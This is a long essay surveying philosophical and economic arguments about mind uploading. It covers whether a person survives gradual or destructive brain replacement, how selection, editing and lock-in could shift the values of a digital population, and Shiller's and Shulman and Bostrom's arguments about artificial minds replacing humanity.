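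Most people would probably feel the same, but this is weak evidence because nobody has ever had to anticipate two futures at once. Parfit's followers could reasonably say that, before the scan, Olson has equal reason to fear both. Olson admits he may be wrong about what matters here.

### Replacing a brain slowly

Chalmers argues for optimism with a case in which a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, for 100 months, with silicon that does the same job. Dave is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems to change him more than that one did. So the person with the silicon brain at the end is still Dave. To reject this conclusion, a critic might have to say that one of the steps killed him. But the surgeon could make the steps as small as a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying.

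Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives when it takes 100 months, he should survive when it takes several hours, and he could stay awake throughout with one unbroken stream of consciousness. Minutes or seconds seem no different. The limiting case is replacing the whole brain at once, which is much the same as a destructive scan. So Dave should survive that too, which leaves Chalmers with plausible arguments for two opposite conclusions.

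A critic can answer that small losses add up. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Dave might likewise survive a little less each month. Chalmers replies that the matter in everybody's brain is gradually replaced, so the critic would have to explain why this doesn't slowly kill people too.

The robotics researcher Keith Wiley and the neuroscientist Randal Koene defend the later steps of the argument. Replacing the brain's neurons at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no rate at which survival would suddenly become death. They make the same argument about distance. In *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, published by the technology think tank IEET, Wiley notes that even in gradual replacement each neuron's function jumps to a device tens or hundreds of microns away. He thinks that if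 a short jump is harmless, a long one should be too.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider also think that the fast and slow procedures raise the same problems, but conclude that there is good reason to be pessimistic about both. According to Olson, one of their objections is that uploading leaves a gap in a person's existence, and that material things can't stop existing and start again. With a destructive scan, the gap would last at least several weeks, during which there would be dead tissue and then data, but no working brain. A patient whose brain activity stops briefly during surgery is a poor comparison, because the brain is still there.

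Olson can't follow their argument that gaps are impossible, but he reaches a similar conclusion about scanning. He thinks a material thing must keep some of its matter from one moment to the next. Nobody can send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message, and he sees no reason a person would be different. This objection doesn't apply to gradual replacement, where most of the brain stays in place at each step.

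Weber agrees that speed matters and tries to explain why. An object lasts, he argues, when its own earlier states cause its later ones. New parts contribute to this only after they have settled in. Take an object with 100 parts, in which a new part needs three steps to settle. If r parts change at each step, the percentage of settled parts is

100 − 3r

If one of an object's 100 parts is replaced at each step, 97 per cent of the parts are settled. If ten are replaced at each step, 70 per cent are settled. If all 100 are replaced at once, none are settled, and Weber thinks a new object has taken the old one's place. He concludes that people could survive gradual replacement but not a destructive scan.

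How slowly the neurons must be replaced depends on how long an artificial neuron takes to settle in, which nobody knows. Suppose a surgeon replaces all 86 billion neurons in an hour, or about 24 million a second. If each device settles within a tenth of a second, only about 0.003 per cent of the brain is unsettled at any time, so an hour is very slow. But an hour is practically instantaneous if settling takes a day because the device has to take part in sleep and learning.

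If Weber is right, uploads would also lose most of the advantages of being digital. If a person can't survive being copied from a brain to a computer, they presumably can't survive being copied from one computer to another. Someone who uploaded gradually would still die if their hardware failed, even if a perfect backup started running the next day. They could move to better hardware only by replacing the old chips a few at a time.

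In *Mind uploading*, published in the same book as Chalmers's chapter, Pigliucci (2014) rejects the optimistic case more completely. He doubts that a computer could run a mind at all, which is an objection about consciousness. But he also regards a destructive scan as duplication followed by death, whatever the duplicate is like. This is essentially the argument about BioDave and DigiDave, and it has the same limits. It is persuasive against scanning, but it doesn't show that someone would die during a slow replacement that never produced a second person. Followers of Parfit could also accept that Dave has died but deny that this is as bad as it sounds.

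Chalmers leans towards optimism even about destructive scans, but would hesitate before having one. He would be happy to upload gradually. This order seems right, since gradual replacement counts as survival under more theories, but it is also much harder. A laboratory can slice a dead brain with existing instruments, while gradual replacement needs billions of devices that can each learn the behaviour of a living neuron without harming it.

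### Copies with small errors

These arguments assume a perfect copy, which no laboratory could make. An upload with slightly wrong update rules might resemble Maria after years on a drug that changes how she responds to emotion, as some antidepressants do. Her family might say she wasn't herself, but they wouldn't think she had died. So if a perfect upload would be Maria, one with small errors probably would be too.

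Errors in an upload's learning can accumulate. In a hypothetical case, a healthy person keeps 99.5 per cent of their memories and character traits from one year to the next, while a faulty upload keeps 98 per cent. After 50 years of experience, the person has kept 78 per cent and the upload 36 per cent. The upload falls below half after about 34 years of experience, which takes about seven calendar years at five times human speed and less than two weeks at a thousand times.

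Whether Maria has then ceased to exist depends on the theory. An old man may remember almost nothing of being five, yet he is the same person as the boy, because each day of his life was closely linked to the next. The faulty upload has the same kind of chain. But if Maria cares about how much of herself is left, as Parfit thought reasonable, she could lose most of what she wanted to preserve without dying at any particular moment.

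This problem is worse for reconstruction from records. Letters and videos reveal little about what someone never mentioned, so a machine would have to fill the gaps with guesses. Two reconstructions of the same dead man could both fit every record but differ on whom he had secretly loved.

### What this means for the transition

If the wide psychological theory is right, a population that uploads by destructive scan survives in digital form, whereas biological theories imply that each generation has died and left detailed copies of itself. On Parfit's view, this difference matters much less than it seems, because the copies have nearly everything that people should want from their own future.

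If a destructive scan is death, how much life people lose by uploading depends on how old they are when they do it. In the earlier example, everybody lived to exactly 80 and then uploaded. They would die at 80, as they would have done anyway, but leave a copy behind. They would miss the long future they hoped for, but lose no years they would otherwise have had. If 100 million people uploaded at 30 instead, they would each lose 50 years, for a total of five billion.

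If 1,000 scanned people are copied into 990 billion uploads, then even on the most generous theory of personal identity, only 1,000 of the world's 10 billion people have become uploads, and everyone else lives and dies as before. Since the forecast depends mainly on copying, it could come true whichever theory is correct, and most people would still die.

Theories of identity could still affect how many people agree to be scanned. Chalmers expects gradual uploading to persuade almost everyone, because friends who had done it would behave normally and say they were still there. He thinks the belief that they had died would come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But uploads would say they had survived, and that they were conscious, whether or not either was true. As their share of the population grew, uploads would increasingly settle the question, and few of them would want to conclude that they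 were not the people who had been scanned.

Societies would have to decide in law and custom whether an upload is the person who was scanned, long before philosophers settled the question. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, emphasise this social side of identity. If a society lets uploads keep their names, marriages and property, then for most everyday purposes they are the people who were scanned.

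No single rule would work for everything, however. If a murderer could escape punishment by making ten copies of himself, because none of them was strictly the person who fired the gun, many murderers would do so. Courts might therefore hold all ten fully responsible. But if he also owed a bank $100,000, the bank could not fairly collect the full sum from each copy and end up with $1 million. Debts and property would have to be divided among the copies.

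### Whether a digital population would be humanity

A digital population might continue humanity even if no individual survived uploading, since humanity has always outlived its members. It also might not, even if a few people did survive. Several things could connect the two populations, and they don't always occur together.

Whether humanity would survive uploading is easiest to answer in biological terms. *Homo sapiens* is a line of organisms that reproduce with one another, and uploads have no bodies and no genes to pass on. If the last biological human uploaded, the species would be extinct, even if every upload was the same person who was scanned. But people often use "humanity" to mean something else, such as everyone who belongs to a shared history, and that could include uploads.

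*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) follows the Transhumanist FAQ in defining posthumans as beings so radically enhanced that they are no longer clearly human by present standards. An upload with ordinary human abilities, living in a virtual copy of her old house, is hard to classify under this definition because she has no human body but keeps almost everything else people usually mean by "human".

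Descent is a weaker test than identity. An upload descends from a human being more directly than a child does, because it inherits a whole mind. But artificial minds that learned from human books and conversations also descend from humanity in a sense, as would the machine culture that Moravec imagined taking over from biology. Anyone who thinks uploads continue humanity while artificial minds don't must therefore base the distinction on what each inherits, and memory is the obvious candidate.

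Uploads would remember being human, which no artificial mind could truthfully claim. How much of humanity they remembered would depend on who was scanned. A population descended from 1,000 people would remember 1,000 childhoods, 990 million times over. People speak about 7,000 languages, so most might have no native speaker among the originals. The population would continue some human lives in great detail but preserve very little of most human cultures. Similarly, when a few animals colonise an island, their descendants carry only a fraction of the species' genetic variety.

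Recordings, books and institutions could preserve part of the rest. No member of the University of Oxford in 1300 is alive today, but the university still exists because new members joined a few at a time and learned its customs from older ones. Digital minds could take over courts, churches and universities in the same way.

The speed of replacement might also matter here. If the digital population grows by 10 per cent a year, just over 60 per cent of digital minds will have been copied within the past ten years. If it doubles every month, half will have been copied within the past month. An institution would have too little time to teach human newcomers who arrived that fast. Copies have less to learn because they already know the language, the laws and the gossip, so they could keep an institution going through growth that would overwhelm it if the newcomers were children.

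Survival is more plausibly a matter of convention for populations than for individuals. Chalmers thinks that whether a ship with entirely new planks is the same ship may be a question about words, while personal survival seems to go deeper. Humanity is more like the ship, since it has no single stream of consciousness that could continue or end. The eastern Roman Empire lasted nearly a thousand years after the western half fell. Its people mostly spoke Greek and for long periods didn't control Rome, but they called themselves Romans, and historians later called them Byzantines. We could know everything about their ancestry, laws and language without discovering a further fact about whether they were really Roman.

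Of the possible links, memory and shared institutions probably matter most. Descent is too broad a criterion, and a biological one would exclude a woman who uploaded last week and still calls her children every Sunday. These links also come in degrees. A world in which most people uploaded and kept their languages and communities would continue humanity far more fully than one filled with copies of a few hundred programmers, even if one per cent of the population were biological in both.

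## How human values could change in a digital population

Digital minds could keep humanity's memories and institutions and still come to want very different things. Uploads would start with the values of the people they were copied from. An upload of a mother would still love her children and disapprove of the same things as before, because those values would be copied with her brain. Engineers who build an artificial mind, by contrast, have to give it values and may get them wrong. In a 2012 talk, Hanson expected emulations to remember being human and to keep falling in love, arguing and gossiping.

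Copying also passes on values more faithfully than raising children does. A child adopts some of its parents' attitudes and rejects others, but a copy starts with all of the original person's attitudes. This is a good reason to expect the first uploads to have human values, but a weaker reason to expect a population of 990 billion to keep them, because some people's copies will multiply much faster than others' and owners may alter their copies.

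### The founders

Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that most uploads would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks at most a thousand people would provide all the variety in values and skills the economy needed. In 1994 Hanson suggested that the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every type of job, because they would have the most experience and a proven record. He argued that delaying uploading would make this worse, since cheaper hardware would give the first arrivals an even bigger advantage.

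Biologists call this a founder effect. By itself, a small number of founders would have little effect on common values. If a lottery chose 300 people, a value held by half of humanity would probably be held by between 44 and 56 per cent of them. Rare values would be more likely to disappear. If one person in 1,000 has a particular conviction, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 would have it.

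But employers would not use a lottery. Suppose that productivity and a willingness to put work before family both follow bell curves, with a weak correlation of 0.3. The 300 most productive of eight billion people would be about 5.5 standard deviations above average in productivity (a standard deviation measures the typical spread). On average, they would be

0.3 × 5.5 = 1.65

standard deviations above average in putting work first, which is higher than 95 per cent of people. Real traits may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so this is only a rough guide. It does show that choosing people for one quality can produce a population with unusual views on something else.

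Hanson expects typical uploads to be as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. They would tend to be married, religious, conscientious and agreeable. Most would have lived at least 50 subjective years, and he expects their age to make them more trusting and less likely to lie or commit crimes. They might be pleasant neighbours, but very few of them would be children, idlers or rebels. If employers also preferred docile people, as Caplan expects, the population would be even less varied.

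### Selection among copies

Even if the founders were a fair sample of humanity, some lineages would grow faster than others. Take two lineages of equal size, one growing at 7 per cent a year and the other at 8 per cent. After 300 years, the ratio between them is

e^((0.08 − 0.07) × 300) = e³ = 20 to 1

The slower-growing lineage has grown more than a billionfold, but its share of the combined population has fallen from half to under 5 per cent. If the other lineage grew faster because its members cared less about holidays, the average member of the population now cares less about holidays than before, even though no individual has changed their mind.

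The ratio between the two lineages depends on the faster one's proportional advantage and the total growth, so speeding up both equally only makes them reach a given ratio sooner. If the slower lineage doubled every month and the faster one still grew a seventh faster, the ratio would reach 20 to 1 in about 30 months.

Breeders use a simple formula for selection:

R = h² × S

The breeder's equation is R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, h² is the fraction of that difference they pass on, and R is the change in the next generation. If children inherit 30 per cent of their parents' unusual patience, h² is 0.3. For copies of an upload, h² is close to 1, so the same selection works more than three times as fast. Accurate copying therefore preserves each upload's values but also makes selection between uploads more powerful.

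Hanson expects selection in the long run to favour most the lineages that spend money on copies, training and leisure only when it pays. People who copied themselves as often as possible would become numerous for a while but run short of money, and people who were reluctant to make copies would also lose ground. He expects the most successful lineages to give up "frills" that add nothing to long-term productivity.

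Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a copy is offered a risky job that will probably fail, leaving it unable to pay for its hardware. Someone who sees the copy's end as death will refuse, while someone who compares it to forgetting a drunken party may accept and sometimes make a lot of money. Hanson thinks selection would favour the second attitude. He thinks the desire for children may be the hardest value to change, but raising a child would be a poor investment when trained adults could be copied.

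Low wages would make selection harsher. If hardware costs 50 cents an hour and competition has pushed pay down to 51 cents, a lineage that produces 5 per cent less earns about 48 cents and can't cover its hardware. It would disappear instead of growing slowly, unless somebody subsidised it.

This pressure to work hard exists only if uploads have jobs. If artificial minds do the work instead, the number of copies of each upload will depend on how much money it has and wants to spend on copying itself. Selection would then favour careful savers and people who enjoy their own company, and might do little harm to art or leisure.

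### Whether competition would remove play and art

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that minds could keep becoming more complex and intelligent while losing everything that makes them worth having. People play, joke, dance and make art partly because these things once helped their ancestors to survive or find mates. Wit, for example, shows that a person has a quick mind. If uploads could prove their abilities more easily, perhaps by letting an auditor inspect them, wit would bring no advantage, and the most successful minds might do nothing but dull work.

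In another of his scenarios, uploads replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the same job more efficiently. They might buy a module for arithmetic, then one for planning, and continue until no person with experiences remained. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor (2017) compares the early steps to relying on satellite navigation now and letting an AI write one's blog in the future.

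The post distinguishes this kind of gradual loss from one that happens in a single step. If people agreed that a single change would remove what they cared about, they could refuse it. Small changes are harder to resist because each seems to gain more than it loses. Suppose each upgrade raises someone's output by 1 per cent and removes a thousandth of what they still care about. After 1,000 upgrades, their output is about 21,000 times as high, but only 37 per cent of what they cared about is left. Whether they are worse off overall depends on whether more of one thing can make up for the loss of another. For example, playing much more chess might not make up for losing friendship.

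In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines machines and software eventually replacing everyone in the economy. In his example, a battery company replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its only customers are other companies' trucks. The economy keeps growing and may even settle other planets, but nobody benefits. He sees a society of uploads as an early stage of this change.

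The Bayesian Investor post is more hopeful. Its writer thinks engineers could design minds to enjoy work without losing much else of value. He also notes that work eventually stops being useful. Once uploads had turned all nearby matter into efficient computers and sent out the best possible set of space probes, they could spend the rest of their time on fun. Remembering how to have fun would be only a tiny disadvantage, though he admits that tiny disadvantages can add up over enough cycles of reproduction.

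How quickly a lineage that gives up a pleasure outgrows its rivals depends on how much that pleasure slows growth. If caring about art reduced a lineage's growth from 10 per cent a year to 9.99 per cent, a rival that gave up art would be only 3 per cent larger after 300 years, though 22,000 times larger after 100,000 years. If long holidays reduced growth from 10 per cent to 8, a rival that gave them up would be about 400 times larger after 300 years. Over the period that the forecast covers, Bostrom's argument is therefore a strong reason to worry about losing pleasures that slow growth substantially, but a much weaker reason to worry about losing those that barely affect it. It is a reason to worry about losing conscious experience only if unconscious minds can do the same work with noticeably fewer resources, and no one knows whether they can.

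### Editing

Selection can only act on values that people already have, but editing can create new ones. Hanson expects the complexity of the brain to limit this. He thinks uploads are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and more likely to become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. He expects features to last longest if people share them with most mammals or need them to deal with one another.

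Some antidepressants already reduce sexual desire, and stimulants help people concentrate. Alexander thinks software versions of these drugs could go much further, because they could act on only one part of the brain and there would be no body to suffer side effects. Employers might therefore keep every worker on them permanently. He worries most that employers could also control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and motivation. Workers would then want whatever their boss wanted them to want, which he considers worse than slavery.

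Uploads would also make it much easier to discover which edits work, because an experimenter could try each alteration on a fresh copy of the same mind. If only one alteration in 10,000 improved a worker without obvious harm, no surgeon could responsibly search for it in biological patients, but a laboratory that tried a million different alterations on uploads would find about 100. If uploads are conscious, the copies that went mad in the other experiments would have suffered.

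People who controlled their own code would have good reason to protect what they cared about most. A woman who loves her children wouldn't delete that love for higher pay, although she might accept an edit that helped her concentrate. The law on who may edit an upload could therefore matter as much as the technology. But if the few people who agreed to deeper edits were more productive, selection would gradually favour them.

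### Superorganisms

Some groups of copies might behave like a beehive, with members ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) calls such a group of related emulations a superorganism.

Such a group could save a worker's state when they were most alert, load a fresh copy for each short task, then delete the copy and reuse its hardware. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take under an hour. The group could also try new teaching methods on a million members and keep only the best pupils. Uploads who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion, so they would struggle to compete.

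Members wouldn't need very strange values to agree to this. Someone who accepted Parfit's view of survival might think being replaced by a copy from the night before was no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. Even a selfish person about to become two copies, who cared equally about both, would want each to care about the other.

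Shulman's most alarming example is a war between two countries, one made up of superorganisms and the other of ordinary self-interested people. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Each ordinary person would face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas superorganisms might treat the losses as a normal turnover of copies and rebuild with captured resources. The example depends heavily on fast growth, because regaining the lost numbers takes just over three months if the population doubles every month, but 23 years if it grows by 10 per cent a year.

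A readiness to die for shared aims doesn't determine what those aims are. A superorganism could consist of copies of a devoted nurse or of a fanatic. Shulman points out that a superorganism could staff an entire police force with identical loyalties, perhaps with an officer for every other resident, and that this force could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

Superorganisms would also have weaknesses. A lie that fooled one member would probably fool them all, and a worker who was restored every hour would forget what they had just learned. Hanson thinks large families of copies could do worse in creative trades because their members think alike. Superorganisms therefore seem most likely to dominate routine work and policing, but if they controlled the police, they might be able to control everything else.

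### Fast minds

An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a human would live through 300,000 years in 300 calendar years, about as long as our species has existed. At five times human speed, it would live through 1,500 years. Customs, religions and loyalties could change many times while the children of the first volunteers were still alive. If a biological parliament spent a month debating one of these changes, 83 years would pass for uploads running at a thousand times human speed.

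How far a digital mind's values drift depends on how much continuous experience it has, so speed alone doesn't make them drift. If an employer starts a copy of the same saved worker every morning and deletes it every evening, the thousandth copy has the same values as the first. Hanson expects most work to be done by copies that last only a few hours. But the saved worker's skills would eventually become outdated, and the employer would have to let the worker run long enough to learn new ones. The worker's values could also change during that time.

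### Lock-in

The same saved states could stop values from changing at all. Resets, which Karnofsky calls lock-in, could return both citizens and their surroundings to a saved state, for example whenever a different religion was about to become dominant. He adds in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that members of a digital society need not age or die, so no new generation has to replace them, and that their surroundings need not wear out.

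Outsiders could still destroy or hack the computers. But if the society had spread into space, the nearest people who wanted to interfere might be light years away.

Locking in values would be dangerous even if most people at the time approved of them. If Europeans had learned to upload themselves in 1700 and made their laws permanent, they would probably have made slavery permanent. They would have had trouble knowing which of their beliefs their descendants would find appalling, and we have the same trouble. Karnofsky suggests that people could have copies of themselves study a moral question for years, at high speed, before deciding anything irreversible.

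Competition makes it harder to lock in values. A society that kept restoring its citizens to an earlier state would also erase what they had learned since, and rivals might overtake it. Lock-in is therefore most plausible for a society that has no serious rivals or has found a way to reset loyalties without resetting knowledge. It could also follow a period of rapid change, in which values shifted while lineages competed and the winner then froze whatever values it had by then.

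### Values have always changed

Hanson's main reply to worries about value drift is that human values have always changed. He divides history into the eras of foragers, farmers and industry, and argues that people's values followed their circumstances. Turning foragers into farmers took strong cultural pressure, which produced more respect for hierarchy, honour and hard work. As industry made people richer, that pressure weakened, and they drifted back towards forager habits such as travel, leisure and sharing. Uploads would again have little to spare, so Hanson expects them to return to something like farmers' values, though probably with foragers' attitudes to sex.

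On Hanson's account, a farmer from 1500 might find uploads' values more familiar than ours. He asks readers to consider the new era from its inhabitants' point of view before rejecting it, since our ancestors would have rejected us.

Alexander accepts that they would have, but denies that this commits anyone to approving of whatever values come next. He thinks people who claim to welcome all future values usually imagine slightly more progressive versions of their own. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a future where rape was legal, and says its readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Someone can admit that their values are partly an accident of birth and still want to defend them.

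Hanson's comparison shows that refusing to upload wouldn't keep values fixed. Biological evolution could also lead to bad outcomes, though more slowly. But earlier changes in values happened among people who all had bodies, parents and a limited lifespan, and who couldn't edit one another's minds. Those shared conditions may explain why we still enjoy Homer, and most of them would no longer apply. Farming also spread over thousands of years, while Hanson's upload era might last a year or two.

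### Archives

People could store copies of early uploads. A society that suspected its values had drifted could run a stored copy, explain what had happened and ask what it thought. It could also compare the stored copy's answers with those of a present-day copy of the same person, which would measure drift far better than reading old letters.

Hanson expects uploads to save copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. That would take far better storage than we have now, but a basic archive would need little space. If each upload needs 1 to 3 petabytes, 1,000 founders would fit into 1 to 3 exabytes, less than 0.02% of the world's storage in 2025.

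People could learn from an archive that their values had changed and still not care. If they had lost interest in friendship, for example, they would be the ones deciding whether to restore that interest. Archives would protect values much better if founders passed a law at the start giving their stored copies some power, such as a veto over changes to basic rights, though too strong a veto would itself be a kind of lock-in.

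### Limiting selection

Bostrom thought only a globally coordinated policy might prevent the worst outcomes. He uses "singleton" for a single authority able to impose such a policy, which could be a world government or a very strong treaty. A singleton could tax some ways of living and subsidise others until the valuable ones were profitable, so it wouldn't have to forbid competition.

Writers on uploading disagree about how severe such controls should be. In a 2006 debate with Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes wanted strong regulation to slow the change down. Hanson answered that only severe limits on the number of copies of each person could prevent selection, and that these limits would have to be far stricter than China's population policy. He presented this as a fact that regulators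 would have to face, not as a recommendation.

Limiting each person to 1,000 copies would largely remove the founder effect, because 990 billion uploads would then need at least 990 million founders. However, about a tenth of a population of 10 billion would have to volunteer.

The Bayesian Investor post notes that global agreements seem to work when people agree on what they want and can easily detect cheating. Countries succeeded in phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but have had mixed results limiting carbon emissions and nuclear weapons. Protecting human values looks more like the harder cases, because people disagree about which values matter and inspectors might have to understand almost any piece of software.

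But enforcement need not be perfect. Bayesian Investor suggests that authorities could tolerate deviant uploads until they reached about 1 per cent of the population. If the deviant population grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, it would need another 460 years to reach half the total. If its size relative to everyone else doubled every month, it would need less than seven months. Biological officials could easily fail to act in that time, but officials running a thousand times faster would have about 550 subjective years. Acting that late would still be unpleasant, because it would affect almost 10 billion minds, or 1 per cent of 990 billion.

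He thinks waiting would fail if the valuable thing disappeared at the moment of uploading. Uploads would then have such a large advantage over biological humans that governments would have to act before uploads became common.

At the growth rates of 7 to 10 per cent a year that the forecast assumes, modest measures could work well. For example, a tax could cancel the advantage of a lineage that grows at 8 per cent over one that grows at 7 per cent. If the tax lapsed for 30 of the 300 years, the faster lineage would end up only 35 per cent larger than the other, compared with 20 times larger if there were no tax. The tax would still need enough international support to stop fast-growing lineages from moving elsewhere.

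If the population doubled every month, governments run by biological humans would have little chance to correct mistakes. The choice of founders and the rules for copying would have to be right from the start, or fast uploads would have to enforce them. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could police a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, who would regularly be returned to saved states so that they couldn't carry secrets home or change sides. This might work, but only if the superorganisms wanted to protect something humans cared about. He therefore recommends choosing, testing and educating the first emulations carefully, while humans still have influence over them.

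### What "continuity of values" could mean

Whether these measures succeed also depends on what people want to preserve. They might want later minds to share their values. They might care more that later minds revise their values in ways we respect, such as through argument and experience. Or they might want each generation to be able to approve of the next.

| What happens | Same values? | Same ways of revising them? | Would earlier people approve? |
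|---|---|---|---|
| Employers choose unusual founders | In part | Yes | Mainly people like the founders |
| Some lineages outgrow others | No | No, since nobody reconsiders anything | Probably not |
| Owners edit workers for obedience | No | No | No |
| People debate for centuries | Perhaps not | Yes | Often, if they heard the reasons |
| A ruler locks in present values | Yes | No | At first |

Keeping exactly the same values is too strict a standard, because it would count the abolition of slavery as a failure. Keeping the same ways of revising values fits better with how most people regard their own past. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument doesn't usually feel that they have lost their values, but they would feel differently if an employer had made the change for them. This standard also explains why selection is troubling even when nobody is coerced, because selection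 can change what a population cares about without giving anyone a reason to care about something new.

Good methods of changing values can still have terrible results, so it is useful to check whether earlier people would approve of the outcome. Their first reaction would be a poor test, since a medieval farmer would need a long explanation before he could sensibly judge a modern city. An archived upload of an earlier person could live in the new society for years before judging it. The new minds' own approval would be much weaker evidence, because anyone who can edit minds can make them approve of anything.

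If digital minds outnumbered biological humans 99 to 1 within 30 months, as in the fastest versions of the forecast, nearly everyone alive at the start would still be there to ask, so there would be no need to rely on archives.

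## Whether gradual replacement would be a loss

Suppose the digital minds are conscious, happy and decent, and nobody has driven biological humans off their land. Some philosophers think humanity could then reasonably let itself die out. Others think the world would lose something that no number of happy digital lives could replace.

### Shiller's case for giving way

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues in four steps that humanity should eventually make room for something better:

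1. People will be able to make conscious artificial minds whose lives are much better than ours.
2. When people can greatly benefit future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
3. Land, energy and materials are finite, and artificial minds could make better use of them.
4. So once such minds are possible, humanity should let itself die out and leave the resources to them.

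Shiller assumes, mostly without argument, that engineers could reproduce anything neurons do, so artificial minds could fall in love, write novels and doubt themselves. Their makers could also leave out ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires, which we have because evolution favoured survival over happiness.

He defends the second step by comparing it with a rule most people accept. It would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain today, even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody alive in 2200 would have been better off under it. It is hard to maintain here that harming the future is worse than failing to improve it. If our choices determine who exists, they make hardly any particular future person worse off, so a rule against harming the future can only mean that we shouldn't choose less well-being over more, which is also a reason to choose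 improvements. Shiller adds that almost every large policy has some bad effects in the far future, so if only harms counted, people could hardly do anything.

His proposal rules out force and suicide, and would not stop anyone from having children. Each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last people would have both one another and artificial descendants for company. He says this would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't claim that it is a duty.

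A decline of this kind could happen without anyone accepting his argument, simply because birth rates stayed low.

One difficulty for Shiller's argument is how much people alive now would have to sacrifice. A couple might add more happiness to the world by paying for a stranger to raise a child with a happier temperament than by having their own, but few people think they should. For many people, going without children would be one of the biggest sacrifices they could make, so the second step of the argument would not apply to them. People who don't want children will have few anyway. The argument is therefore most relevant to people who are nearly indifferent about having children, and to governments deciding whether to pay for more births.

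### Three objections, and the place of uploads

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes life better because a life without obstacles would be shallow. He replies that engineers could give artificial minds whatever obstacles improve a life, even a tendency to fail at romance. He also thinks it very unlikely that humans already have exactly the right amount of misery.

Another objection is that medicine and genetic engineering could improve humans instead. Shiller expects repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair to be harder than starting afresh. Even perfect humans would need farmland and houses, so the same resources would support fewer humans than digital minds.

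Finally, someone might want to keep humans for variety, as people want to keep giant pandas. Shiller thinks artificial minds could be far more varied than humans, who have similar bodies and goals. He also doubts it is fair to create people with worse lives just to add variety. But he would accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities.

These replies work well against anyone who values humans for some feature, because a designer could copy it, but less well against someone who values the humans who actually exist. Shiller says sceptics can read his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he admits that humans might have some irreplaceable value he has not considered.

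Uploads only partly fit his argument. They would escape ageing but keep the original person's jealousy, prejudice and bad habits, so they wouldn't satisfy his assumption that the new minds lack human vices. On today's chips, they would also use thousands of times more energy than a person.

Shiller's reasoning implies that uploads, too, should probably give way to artificial minds if those minds are cheaper to run and have better lives. But uploading has the advantage over replacement that, if people survive the scan, it benefits people who already exist and doesn't require them to give way to anyone.

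### More welfare from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom defend Shiller's third step in more detail. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is far better than any human at turning resources into well-being, and describe nine ways to make one. Several of these would be difficult or impossible for an unedited upload.

| Way to gain more welfare | How a designed mind could do it | An unedited upload |
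|---|---|---|
| Fast reproduction | Copies appear as quickly as hardware does | Yes |
| Low cost of living | Virtual houses and travel cost little | Yes, once hardware is cheap |
| Speed | A thousand years of experience fit into one | Yes, on fast enough hardware |
| More time spent happy | Its makers leave out boredom and most pain | No |
| Stronger pleasures | Bliss is as intense as the worst torment | No |
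| Easily satisfied desires | It wants only that at least fourteen stars exist | No |
| Stronger desires | Possible, but hard to compare between minds | No |
| Friendship, knowledge and achievement | It has better memory and never loses motivation | To some extent |
| A more efficient size of mind | It is much larger or smaller than a human mind | No |

The gains from digital minds' lower energy needs alone could be large. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Running a mind faster would give it more life per calendar year, but not per unit of energy if its energy use rises in proportion to its speed.

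Shulman and Bostrom base their expectation of stronger pleasures on evolution. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance. The idea is plausible but speculative, since no one knows how intense a pleasure can be.

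Whether the mind in the stars example has a good life depends on what well-being is. If a good life is getting what one wants, a mind that wants only that fourteen stars exist has a perfect life while using almost no resources. Many people would sooner reject that theory than fill the world with such minds. But Shulman and Bostrom's general conclusion doesn't depend on that theory, because digital minds could also have more pleasure, more knowledge or deeper friendships.

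### Whether efficiency gives someone a stronger claim

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. If people should always maximise total well-being, as utilitarianism holds, they should sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick thought this discredited the theory. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the simple utilitarian view likewise implies that, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans should hand over all resources and perish unless they are still useful.

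Many moral theories reject this. If people have rights over their property, giving it all to a happier being is generous but not required, and taking other people's property to give to that being is wrong. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary rules such as equal welfare payments would transfer a great deal to a digital majority.

Utilitarians could protect humanity by giving less weight to extra welfare in a group that already has a lot. Suppose digital minds get k times as much welfare from resources as humans do, and humans receive a fraction x of everything. If the value of each group's welfare is its square root, the total is

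√x + √(k(1 − x))

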